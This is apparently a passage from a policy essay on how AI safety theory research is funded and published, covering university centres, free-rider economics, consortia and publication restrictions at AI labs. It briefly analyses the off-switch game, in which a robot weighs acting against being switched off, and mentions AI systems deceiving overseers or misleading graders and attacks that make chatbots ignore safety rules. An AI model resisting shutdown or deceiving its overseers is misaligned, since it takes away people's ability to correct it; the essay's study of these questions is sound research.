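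The members of an NSF centre have more protection against such a change because their board has to approve the centre's bylaws. They have also paid for the research, so they have a reason to object if its purpose changes, whereas most members of the NIST consortium had much less at stake.

### What universities offer, and what they control

A research centre with company members usually belongs to a university, as do many without them. Universities offer theorists doctoral students and tenure, a permanent post that a university can end only in exceptional circumstances. Tenure protects a professor who spends three years on a proof and fails. Universities can also hold seminars, which cost almost nothing and can attract mathematicians who have never thought about AI.

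In 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, with a grant of about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. It has no company members, and companies do not vote on its projects.

One of its early results, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), came from a doctoral student, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and three Berkeley professors. They considered a robot that does not know how much a possible action is worth to a person. If U is that value, the robot has three options:

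- It can act at once, which is worth the average value of U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always judges correctly, this is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than either of the other two values.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, while letting the person decide is worth 6, because the person stops the robot whenever the action would be harmful. A robot that is uncertain about what people want therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone.

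The argument has limits. If the robot is certain of U, it gains nothing by asking. Also, if the person judges wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot does better by acting alone once e is above 0.4.

Students have also carried the centre's ideas elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT. Rohin Shah, who started the Alignment Newsletter as a doctoral student at the centre, joined DeepMind. Companies can gain from a university centre by hiring its former students, without paying for a membership. Some professors also hold dual appointments and work at a company for part of the week.

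The drawbacks are mostly administrative. Universities have fixed pay scales and slow procedures for hiring and buying equipment. In 2017, Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Berkeley centre, founded a separate nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which could hire people and buy services for university groups more quickly than the universities could. This was a practical solution, but it required donors to fund a second organisation.

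Departmental control is a more serious risk, as the closure of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shows. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 to study the largest risks and opportunities facing humanity, and its researchers were among the first academics to take the dangers of advanced AI seriously. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and closed on 16 April 2024.

According to the institute's website, the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's senior researchers, wrote in its final report that the faculty's rigid rules and slow decisions had gradually suffocated a group used to moving quickly. He also blamed the institute for putting too little effort into its relationship with the faculty and for misjudging several times how other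 parts of the university would receive its messages.

Oxford gave a much shorter account, saying it had decided to close the institute after one of its regular reviews of how it organises research. It acknowledged the institute's contribution to a new field and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. Its account does not explain why the faculty imposed the freeze, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the closure was reasonable.

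The case shows that donations cannot save a centre if its host won't let it hire. Most of the institute's researchers were on fixed-term contracts, without the protection of tenure. Its AI governance group had already left in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, now called the Centre for the Governance of AI, and survived. Theorists who set up a centre at a university could ask in advance for similar protection, such as a written right to move their grants and staff to another host.

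### University theory programmes in 2025 and 2026

Only a little of universities' AI research is safety theory, and most of that comes from small groups rather than centres with company members. The 2026 papers on debate, by researchers at MIT, UT Austin and Berkeley, are typical of this small-group work. Carnegie Mellon is unusual in having a dedicated centre, CoRe Safe AI.

The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, also at Berkeley, comes closer to pooling research. It hosts theorists for programmes that typically last a semester. During a special year on large language models in 2024 and 2025, it held a workshop on alignment, trust, watermarking and copyright, and another on language models with safety guarantees. These took up about two weeks of the year, and not every talk was about theory or safety. Still, this is an easy way for complexity theorists to meet safety researchers,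 because nobody has to change employer or sign over any rights.

British universities are also getting new money for AI, which Saran (2026), in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, described as a more grassroots approach by a country that cannot match big technology companies' cash and computing power. The £60 million is more than twice the size of the Alignment Project, but it funds AI research in general and should not count as money for safety theory. The same is true of the lab jointly founded by Imperial, Oxford and University College London, which will benefit from Nvidia's computing pledge.

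Even a small share of such funding would help theorists. For example, 5% of the £60 million would pay for more than six average grants from the Alignment Project.

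## Why would companies, universities and researchers take part?

Companies pay for joint research when they expect to gain more than they contribute. Safety theory is a hard case, because a company can use a published theorem whether or not it helped fund the work. Universities and researchers take part for other reasons, which concern freedom as much as money.

### Why each company waits for the others

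Suppose three companies can each fund shared theoretical research, and every £1 any of them spends is worth £0.50 to each company, perhaps because it prevents failures that would cost them customers. Each £1 is then worth £1.50 to the three companies in total. But a company that pays alone gets back only £0.50 of every £1, so it loses money on research that is good value for the group.

| Companies that pay £1 million | Net result for each payer | Net result for each non-payer |
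|---|---|---|
| None | – | £0 |
| One | −£0.5 million | +£0.5 million |
| Two | £0 | +£1 million |
| Three | +£0.5 million | – |

A company is £0.5 million better off keeping its money, whatever the other two do. If all three reason this way, nobody pays and nobody gains, although each could have gained £0.5 million. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

A binding contract that takes effect only if all three companies sign would give each of them a reason to join. A company that refused could no longer benefit from research that the others pay for, because there wouldn't be any. It would have to choose between £0 and a gain of £0.5 million, so it would sign. The contract would also have to stop members from leaving once the others have paid. Membership of a National Science Foundation centre is a much weaker commitment, because companies renew it each year.

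The contract works less well if a fourth company would also benefit. If the fourth company stays out and the other three go ahead, it gains £1.5 million and pays nothing, while each of them gains only £0.5 million. Each of the four would therefore prefer to be the one that stays out. They could agree to cancel the research unless all four sign, but the threat is hard to believe because three companies would still profit from going ahead. A joint body can reserve something for its members, such as an early look at results or a vote on projects, but the more it reserves, the less open its research becomes. A government can avoid the problem by paying for the research out of taxes.

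The example assumes that all companies gain equally and care only about the research. A company with most of the market might gain more than £1 from each £1 it spends, and would then pay even if no other company did. Companies may also contribute to improve their reputation, meet people they want to hire, or influence what researchers study. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project shows that companies sometimes pay without a contract that binds their rivals, but OpenAI can decline to give again.

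### When research belongs in a university

The free-rider problem explains why companies spend too little on shared theory, but not why professors should do the work, since a government could pay companies to do it. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) gives a reason for using universities that would hold even if companies could own every idea. In its model, universities let researchers choose their own projects and methods, while companies tell them what to do. Researchers value that choice, so companies have to pay them more.

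In a simplified version, a company pays an extra wage z to direct a researcher. Work on the path the company wants succeeds with probability p and is then worth V. A free researcher chooses that path with probability α and otherwise does something of no commercial value. Direction therefore adds (1 − α)pV on average, and freedom is better when

z > (1 − α)pV

If the extra wage z is £60,000, p is 0.2 and α is 0.5, direction adds a tenth of V, so it is worth the extra wage only when V is above £600,000. Direction would add £40,000 for a result worth £400,000, which is less than the extra wage, and £100,000 for a result worth £1 million, which is more.

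The full model also explains the extra wage. A researcher who has to follow the path she likes less suffers a cost of, say, £120,000. There is a one in two chance of this, so she asks for £60,000 more. If she were more likely to enjoy the desired path, she would waste less time when free to choose, but she would also ask for less to accept direction. These two effects cancel out, so the switch stays at £600,000 whatever the value of α.

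Most research needs several steps before it is worth anything, so the value of an early success depends on the chance of completing the rest. Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages all succeed. If there is a one in a thousand chance of completing the last nine, success in the first is worth roughly $10 million.

The next table applies the same reasoning to a three-stage project with a final prize of £10 million. For each stage, a company pays a researcher £80,000 and a university pays a doctoral student £20,000. The other numbers are unchanged. The table starts with the final stage because the value of success at each stage is the best result available at the next one.

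| Stage | Value of success | Expected gain in a company | Expected gain in a university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | £10 million | £1.92 million | £980,000 |
| Second | £1.92 million | £304,000 | £172,000 |
| First | £304,000 | −£19,200 | £10,400 |

No company would start this project, but a university could complete the first stage and hand the project over to a company. Aghion and colleagues prove more generally that moving a line of research from a company back to a university is never worthwhile, and that a line with enough stages cannot be profitable if companies carry out every stage.

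Handing research to companies too early can also make it less likely to succeed. In one example, an eight-stage project has a 7.8% chance of success if it spends the first three stages in universities, but only 4.4% if a company takes over after the first, because the company hires so few researchers for the second stage. The example assumes academic wages are zero, which exaggerates the difference.

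Much of alignment theory is at an early stage in this sense. Researchers have worked on debate for eight years and still need experiments to find out whether real training reaches the honest equilibrium. The model therefore gives a reason to do such work in universities or in institutes that offer similar freedom.

A researcher who leaves the desired path may also discover something better. Suppose each detour has a 5% chance of starting a new line of research worth £2 million. A detour is then worth £100,000 on average, and the switching point rises from £600,000 to £1.1 million. Complexity theorists studied fractional block sensitivity before anyone proposed debate. An AI company would have considered that work a detour, but the 2026 debate protocol relies on it.

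There is little direct evidence for this part of the model. Aghion and colleagues cite research on 49 venture-backed companies. Only one of them changed its main line of business between its first business plan and the three years after it went public. This fits the prediction that companies develop an idea narrowly, but it doesn't show that universities would have done more with the same ideas.

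Companies can offer some freedom too. Aghion and colleagues mention 3M and Google, which let certain employees spend a day a week on their own research. But managers gain more from interfering as a project gets closer to making a profit, and a company can't easily promise that they won't. University administrators earn nothing from a successful product, so they have less reason to interfere. A joint body's promise of independence is likewise easier to believe if the people who could break it wouldn't profit from doing so.

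A middle way is to leave researchers free but offer a modest reward for useful work. Suppose half of those who would otherwise take another path would switch for £5,000. Paying that sum to everyone on the desired path raises α from 0.5 to 0.75. For a result worth £400,000, this adds £20,000 per researcher at a cost of at most £5,000. Grants for safety topics from a shared fund work similarly, since professors who strongly prefer other problems can ignore them.

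### When the benefit is public safety

In the model, V is money that somebody can earn, but much of the value of a safety theorem may go to people who never pay for it. Suppose a proof would be worth £10 million to the public but only £300,000 to the company that funds it. If a researcher who costs £80,000 has a one in five chance of finding the proof, the company expects to earn £60,000 from her work, so it doesn't hire her.

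If the funder cares about the whole £10 million, then in the model it is better to direct researchers than to leave the work to free academics, because direction adds £1 million to the expected benefit for only £60,000 in extra wages. Public value is a reason to spend public money, but by itself it favours a public institute that tells researchers what to do.

That conclusion assumes that the director knows which path is right, and in alignment nobody does. Imagine ten researchers and two approaches, only one of which can work. Each researcher on the right approach has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds depends on how they choose:

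- If a director puts all ten on one approach and has a 55% chance of picking the right one, it is 49%.
- If the ten are free but all follow the same fashion, which is as likely to be wrong as right, it is 45%.
- If the ten are free and choose independently, it is 65%.
- If a director puts five on each approach, it is 67%.

The spread of approaches matters more here than who chooses them. Letting researchers choose their own approaches works well when they disagree. Aghion and colleagues assume that all researchers at a given stage prefer the same path, which makes this freedom look worse than it may be in a field with many schools of thought. Resolution tries to get a similar spread within one institute by using separate teams. A shared fund can get it more cheaply by supporting groups that already disagree.

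### What researchers give up for freedom

The model works only if researchers accept lower pay in return for freedom. This is hard to confirm by comparing salaries, because the best researchers may get both more freedom and more money, which could hide the trade-off.

Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared the job offers that individual biologists received after their postdoctoral work, so differences in ability between people could not distort the result. Jobs that allowed more science, such as the freedom to publish or to pursue one's own research, paid less. Aghion and colleagues put the difference at roughly 20–30% of salary. At 25%, a researcher offered £100,000 by a company that controlled her work would be offered about £75,000 by one that gave her that freedom.

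The result held when Stern left out university offers, so it doesn't merely reflect low academic pay. However, it appeared only in comparisons between offers made to the same person.

The figure has two main weaknesses as a guide to safety theory: it comes from biologists more than 20 years ago, and it covers only people who attracted more than one kind of offer. Aghion and colleagues point out that some scientists might refuse to work for a company at any salary. Such people may never receive a company's offer, so the average would understate how much scientists as a whole value freedom.

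A later survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, *The Price of Silence*, found that the extra pay they would want for a company job that restricted publishing varied widely. Some wanted none. Scientists who valued publishing as a way to advance knowledge wanted more than those who valued it mainly for their careers. More able and better-trained scientists also wanted more. If theorists are similar, a lab that restricts papers will have to pay the most for the people it most wants, and a joint body that lets them publish will have an advantage in hiring them. But the survey asked about preferences, and people may act differently when they have a real offer.

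As expected, universities and most nonprofits currently pay the least for AI safety work, Resolution pays more and industry labs pay the most. A researcher willing to take 25% less than a lab's offer of $460,000 would accept $345,000, which is about Resolution's second salary level in Berkeley, so Resolution could compete for her. If company shares raised the lab's offer to $1.5 million, she would want more than $1.1 million at the same discount, which is above Resolution's highest salary.

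These differences don't measure how much theorists value freedom, because labs may hire different people and shares carry a risk that a salary doesn't. Some researchers might accept less pay to work at a lab because they want access to its models or influence over its decisions. Jacob Tsimerman at first thought a lab was the best place for him to work on safety. For someone with that view, the extra wage z could be negative.

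Universities therefore have reason to protect the freedom they offer researchers. A university that gives companies control over topics or publication in exchange for fees may have to compete with labs on salary, and it would usually lose.

### What earlier consortia did to their members' research

Companies that pool research may do less of their own. The best-known test of this concerns SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American chip manufacturers formed in 1987 with about $100 million a year from the US government. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied its effects in *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996).

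They considered two explanations of what such a consortium does. Like the binding contract in the free-rider example, it might commit its members to research that also benefits their rivals, which should raise their total research spending. Or it might save them from each paying for the same experiments, which could lower it.

Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip companies and estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year. This supports the second explanation. The members may have learned as much as before for less money, so the drop doesn't mean the consortium failed. But it weakens the case for the subsidy, because companies that save money by sharing have reason to pay for a consortium themselves. The estimate rests on only 14 members, which had chosen to join and may have differed from other companies in ways the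 comparison didn't account for.

In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara studied a much larger number of consortia, all supported by the Japanese government. They counted the patents that companies obtained in each consortium's field before, during and after taking part. Consortia did better when members had more to learn from one another, and seemed to work best on basic research. They did somewhat worse when members competed in the same product markets, though the evidence for this was weaker.

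These findings give reasons both for and against pooling safety theory. It is basic research, and complexity theorists and learning theorists have a lot to learn from each other, but the companies most able to pay for it compete directly. To see why competition matters, suppose that in the free-rider example every £1 of shared research still brings each company £0.50, but also costs it £0.20 in sales because its rivals improve too. Each company then gains only £0.30. If all three contribute £1, each gets back £0.90 for its £1, so even a binding contract isn't worth signing.

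The comparison with chips and Japanese industry breaks down in several places:

- Members of those consortia wanted better products to sell. A safety result may instead tell a company to delay a product or spend more on checking it.
- Patents are a reasonable measure of industrial research but a poor one for theorems, which nobody can patent.
- Two chip companies that run the same experiment waste money. Two safety teams that attack the same question from different assumptions may catch each other's mistakes.
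- The chip companies already did a lot of research that they could cut. Irving says that the labs do hardly any theory, so a joint body could scarcely reduce it.

The last difference is partly reassuring, but a lab could still respond to a joint theory programme by cutting other safety work. A funder could guard against this by asking member companies to report their own safety spending before and after they join. Without those figures, the funder couldn't tell whether a £5 million contribution added new research or was transferred from the company's own safety team.

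### Which results rivals will share

Companies can gain from a joint body without sharing everything. In May 2026, researchers and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei. Their consensus identified "areas of mutual interest", in which a developer has little to lose by working with competitors. These include the level of risk at which a company should act, methods for evaluating risks, standards for managing them, and some ways to verify what a company or country has done.

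The participants' main argument was that an incident at one company harms the others too, because it can turn the public against the whole technology. They compared this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety. They made an exception for sensitive intellectual property, and their consensus does not oblige any company to share anything. They also observed that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In those cases, more shared research would not have given companies the stronger reasons they needed to use those methods.

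Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a mathematical model to study how much safety such companies would pay for if they cared only about profit. In it, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. The agencies can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. An agency bears the cost if its chatbot does something unsafe, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

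The provider's training helps every agency, but each agency's own data suit its needs better. In the model, n examples from the provider help an agency as much as n^ρ of its own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples help as much as 100 of the agency's.

The provider may collect too little data because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose it charges a flat subscription, gets half of the gain from each deal, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the agencies still do some training themselves, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but they negotiate separately, so no deal covers the benefit to all of them. This resembles the free-rider problem among the three companies. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy for the provider might help, and that the government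 could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit. The tax would be their binding joint contribution.

By contrast, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from its rivals.

This paper is purely theoretical. It excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main concern of much alignment theory, and the main version of its model has only one AI provider. "Investment" in the model means more safety data for a particular system rather than a theorem that every lab can use. The paper therefore supports the logic of the free-rider example but doesn't show how large the problem is in safety theory.

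If a method makes a model noticeably more reliable or less likely to embarrass customers, its developer has a commercial reason to keep the method secret. A training technique that prevents bad legal advice, for example, is part of the product. Rivals are more likely to share work on dangers that customers can't see when they choose a model, such as the chance that a future system will deceive its overseers. But companies also have the least commercial reason to pay for that work, so it needs the most money from governments and donors.

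General theorems about oversight, such as those on debate, are among the easiest results to share because they reveal nothing about a company's products. Methods for testing models are also fairly easy to share, though a company may hold back the results of tests on a model it hasn't released.

Companies have less reason to share negative results. If a lab proved that its own training method must fail under certain conditions, publishing the proof could lose it customers or lead to new rules, so it may prefer to fix the problem quietly. A joint body therefore has good reason to employ or fund people who don't depend on the companies whose methods they examine.

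## How does commercial pressure affect what researchers publish?

Researchers at industry labs usually need their employer's permission to publish, so a company can often keep an unwelcome finding to itself. Outsiders rarely see how a lab decides what to publish, and most of what they know comes from current and former staff.

### How a paper gets out of an industry lab

Researchers submit finished drafts for internal review, and people well above their own manager may make the final decision. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI models, spent seven years at Google before leaving for Anthropic. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) praised his day-to-day managers but blamed Google DeepMind's leadership for making approval considerably harder to get than when he joined.

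Reviewers can approve a paper, ask for changes, delay it or stop it. A change can do as much damage as a delay. For example, if a draft reports that a safeguard failed in 40 of 100 attempts and the reviewers replace this with a remark that the safeguard has limitations, the paper comes out on time, but readers no longer learn how often the safeguard failed. Carlini may have had disputes over such changes in mind when he wrote that scientists should publish without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief".

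A company can have several reasons to interfere:

- Competitors could copy a technique that the paper describes. This reason weakens as they work out the technique for themselves.
- The finding could damage the company's reputation. This reason can last for as long as the company sells the product in question.
- Somebody could use the result to cause harm, which is what a dual-use review is for. This reason weakens once there is a defence.

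Concerns about misuse, reputation and trade secrets can all apply to the same paper. If a researcher finds a way to make her employer's chatbot ignore its safety rules, the company's reviewers might worry that criminals will use the method, that customers will lose confidence, or that the paper reveals how the safeguards work. A six-month delay would look the same to outsiders in each case, but the remedies differ. The researcher can leave out details of the attack to prevent misuse, or details of the safeguards to protect a trade secret, and still publish her main result. Leaving out details doesn't resolve a concern about reputation, because the main result is what could make customers lose confidence.

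Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, mention two further reasons why safety research stays inside a company. Publishing it may have national security implications if foreign governments can use it, and sometimes nobody wants to write the paper.

### The restrictions at Google DeepMind

Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* quotes a Washington Post report that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, had run his department like a university, and that it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. In February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Dean told his staff to hold off on sharing their work with the outside world. That April, Google merged its Brain research group into DeepMind.

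In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it even harder to publish research. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect its lead in AI, according to *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026) reports that some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo.

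DeepMind blocked other papers altogether. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers that contained sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of AI models, or comparisons that put Gemini in a bad light. DeepMind also blocked some papers about weaknesses in other companies' models, to avoid appearing hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* gives OpenAI's models as an example.

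The embargo looks like commercial secrecy, and the blocked comparisons look like an attempt to protect Google's reputation. The papers on rivals' weaknesses are harder to classify. Describing a weakness may help an attacker, so a reviewer checking for dual-use risks could also have objected to them, but the reported motive was concern about how Google would look.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and still shared a lot of research. It acknowledged that its policies had changed and said the changes were meant to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

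Several outlets repeated this story, but all relied on the same Financial Times interviews, so their agreement adds little. Carlini's account is better support because he published it under his own name a month earlier. He wrote that he had managed to publish his recent papers only by forcing them through, regardless of the rules. However, he did not describe the specific disputes, and he worked on security, where reviewers have more to worry about than in most fields. Together, the two accounts make it likely that review became stricter, but neither shows how many papers DeepMind delayed or stopped.

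Former employees may also be reluctant to talk. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reported in November 2026 that some DeepMind contracts in Britain forbid staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. A Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has dropped the lifelong restriction for new hires but has not changed existing contracts. British law overrides such clauses when a worker acts in the public interest to reveal, for example, a crime or a danger to health and safety. A complaint that Google withheld a theorem for commercial reasons might well not qualify.

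### Did the rules drive researchers away?

According to ITdaily, an anonymous researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer", and some people gave the restrictions as their direct reason for leaving. The concern makes sense for researchers who might want to return to a university, since universities judge candidates largely by their papers.

The figures that Nolan reported in August 2026 appear to show departures on a large scale. They come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. In 2022–23, DeepMind made 49% of all such hires across Europe, Africa and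 the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share had dropped to 18.6%.

Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, pointed out that this decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. But current and former staff told Nolan about other factors in the same period: large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly asked to build products. Any of these could have led people to leave even without the tighter rules.

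The figures also depend on how many people companies hire. If a company goes from 120 arrivals and 10 departures to 20 arrivals and 10 departures, its ratio falls from 12 to 2 although no more people are leaving. A company that makes 49 of 100 hires in a region has a 49% share, but if it makes another 49 when all companies together make 263, its share falls to 18.6%. DeepMind's workforce in these roles has grown by about 27% a year since 2022, but Anthropic's has grown by 152% and OpenAI's by 97%, both from a much smaller base.

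The embargo applied to generative AI, so if it drove people away, specialists in that area should have left in greater numbers than their colleagues. Zeki found roughly this pattern. Specialists in large language models and in systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of those who left in the past year, but only 15.6% of those who joined, while DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. But rival labs want language-model specialists the most and presumably pay them the most, so higher pay would produce the same pattern.

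Of those who left in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which have commercial secrets of their own. This suggests that freedom to publish was not the main concern for most of them, although Carlini did move from one company to another to get more of it. A stronger test would compare researchers whose papers fell under the embargo with similarly paid colleagues whose papers did not, before and after the embargo began. Zeki's data don't allow that comparison or distinguish safety researchers from others.

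### OpenAI and Anthropic

A dispute at OpenAI in late 2025 concerned economic research rather than safety research. Four people told WIRED anonymously that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reported that his farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI said that it had only expanded the team's scope.

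The motives that are mixed together at DeepMind are easier to tell apart in the OpenAI case. A study of how many jobs AI might eliminate contains no training secrets and would not help an attacker. If the four sources are right, the company was mainly protecting its reputation or its political position.

Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes an internal memo that gives OpenAI's side of the argument. The memo did not object to discussing "hard subjects". It argued that OpenAI is not just a research institution, because it puts AI into the world, so people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes and build solutions. That is a reasonable ambition for a company, but making it a condition for publishing would stop researchers from publishing any problem that nobody yet knows how to solve, and alignment theorists find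 many such problems. A proof that an oversight method must fail is most useful to other researchers before anyone has found a replacement.

Anthropic took a different approach to publishing as of March 2025, according to Carlini. His understanding was that the company did not consider training the best models or designing products to be research, and did not publish that work, but that it did consider safety work research and published it because it believed safety should not be a competitive advantage. He concluded this after more than twenty hours of conversations with staff, from the founders to junior researchers.

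Carlini had not yet started at Anthropic when he wrote this. He admitted that he had received special assurances and did not know whether anyone else could get them. The policy also suits Anthropic commercially. Delaney and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety probably helps a company attract staff and customers, so publishing good news about safety has little commercial downside. A paper showing that one of Anthropic's own safety methods does not work would be a harder test of such a policy.

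### How much sponsors restrict academics

University researchers have more protection, but a company that pays for their work may still want to see it before publication. The 1990 survey of American research centres recorded what companies were allowed to do, while Czarnitzki and colleagues asked German academics what restrictions they had experienced. Among those with industry sponsors, 41% reported partial or full secrecy, compared with 7% of those whose outside funding came from other sources.

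Part of this gap may exist because companies sponsor different kinds of work. An engineer developing a new alloy has more to keep secret than a historian, regardless of who funds them. The researchers therefore also compared academics while holding other factors constant, and estimated that a 10% increase in the share of industry sponsorship raises the probability of delay or secrecy by 4.4 percentage points. If this means ten percentage points of a researcher's funding, a professor whose industry funding rises from 10% to 30% becomes about nine percentage points more likely to face a restriction.

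These numbers come from the 2011 version of the study, published four years before the final article. For safety theorists, 4.4 points is probably too high, because a company has no patent application to file before a theorem is published. But the German estimate covers ordinary industrial sponsors. An AI company that funds research on the safety of its own models has more at stake than a manufacturer that funds work on a better component, because the results could affect whether it is allowed to sell the product.

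### Is safety theory easier to publish?

Two papers on debate theory offer some direct evidence. In June 2025, two months after the Financial Times report, a DeepMind researcher and colleagues at UK AISI released their theorem on debates between a prover and an estimator. In October 2026, the same researcher and three university theorists released a paper showing, among other results, that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can check certain arguments efficiently. DeepMind's stricter rules evidently did not stop either paper, but nobody outside the company knows how long approval took or whether reviewers asked for changes.

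Both papers, like earlier work on debate, reveal nothing about a product, and the negative result applies equally to every company. OpenAI similarly released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which are not safety research, without releasing the model that wrote them.

Delaney and colleagues draw a similar distinction between kinds of experimental work. They consider mechanistic interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, but think some research on robustness, which aims to make models behave reliably on unusual or hostile inputs, is safer to keep private because attackers could use it to defeat a company's defences.

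Theory may become harder to publish as it becomes more useful. Suppose a theorist at a lab proves that any model trained by a certain recipe will eventually learn to mislead the people who grade it. To state the theorem, she has to describe the recipe. The company loses nothing if the recipe is a textbook simplification, but if it is the one behind the company's best-selling model, the paper reveals a trade secret and embarrasses the company. Resolution aims to bring the assumptions of its proofs and the practice of real training closer together. If theorists inside a company succeed at this, the company's reviewers may start to treat their papers like any other paper about the product.

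### What companies publish on safety

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint archive, and assigned each paper to the research area it fitted best.

| Area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback, including debate | 31 |
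| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Tendencies of AI systems to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty of AI systems | 3 |
| Safety by design, including formal proofs | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 |
| Safety of interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control of AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

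Safety by design, the area closest to theory, accounts for two of the 80 papers, or 2.5%. The true share of theory is probably somewhat higher, because the areas describe a paper's purpose, not its method. For instance, a theorem about debate would count as work on human feedback. Even so, the list is consistent with Irving's complaint that the labs do hardly any theory.

Delaney and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to incentives. Companies gain from research that improves their reputation, satisfies regulators or makes their products more useful. Training on human feedback does all of this quickly, since it makes a chatbot more polite and more helpful. Debate is still years from practical use, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to put less effort into it. They also expected safety by design to progress slowly without money from governments, philanthropists or universities.

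These counts are now more than two years old, and safety research has grown a lot since. Safety papers rose from 1.5% of accepted papers at the three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 to 8.3% at the two held so far in 2026, if a language model classified the titles and abstracts correctly. Of 2,328 safety papers since 2019, the model assigned 164 to scalable oversight, which includes experiments as well as theory, and 27 to agent foundations. Most of the growth came from researchers outside specialist safety organisations. The figures combine all types of employer, and theorems with experiments, so they can't show whether companies now publish a larger share of theory.

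The counts also depend on the rules for attributing papers to companies. Delaney and colleagues included a paper if a company had put it on its website or if the first author worked there. Under this rule, the 2025 debate theorem would count as a DeepMind paper, but the October 2026 one would count only if DeepMind posted it, because its first author works at UT Austin. DeepMind staff are authors on 107 of the conference papers but led only 42. The 2024 mapping also had to be corrected because errors in its code had excluded relevant papers.

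### Why a count cannot reveal suppressed work

The main problem with counting published papers is that nobody outside a lab knows how many its researchers wrote, and better counting would not solve this. A lab that publishes all 20 of the safety papers its staff write has the same count as a lab that publishes half of 40. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out unpublished research may be a significant limitation, so they also examined incentives.

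An embargo barely shows in a lab's annual publication totals. If researchers finish two papers a month and the lab starts holding each one for six months, it publishes nothing for the first six months and two papers a month after that. From the second year on, it publishes 24 papers a year, as it would without an embargo, but each comes out six months late.

Selective blocking does more harm. Suppose researchers at a lab test a safety method in ten settings and it works in five. Reviewers let them publish papers on all five successes but only one of the failures. Outsiders who read the six papers would conclude that the method works 83% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Publishing six papers on one method would even make the lab look open. Researchers may also avoid projects they expect reviewers to block, which leaves no unpublished draft to find.

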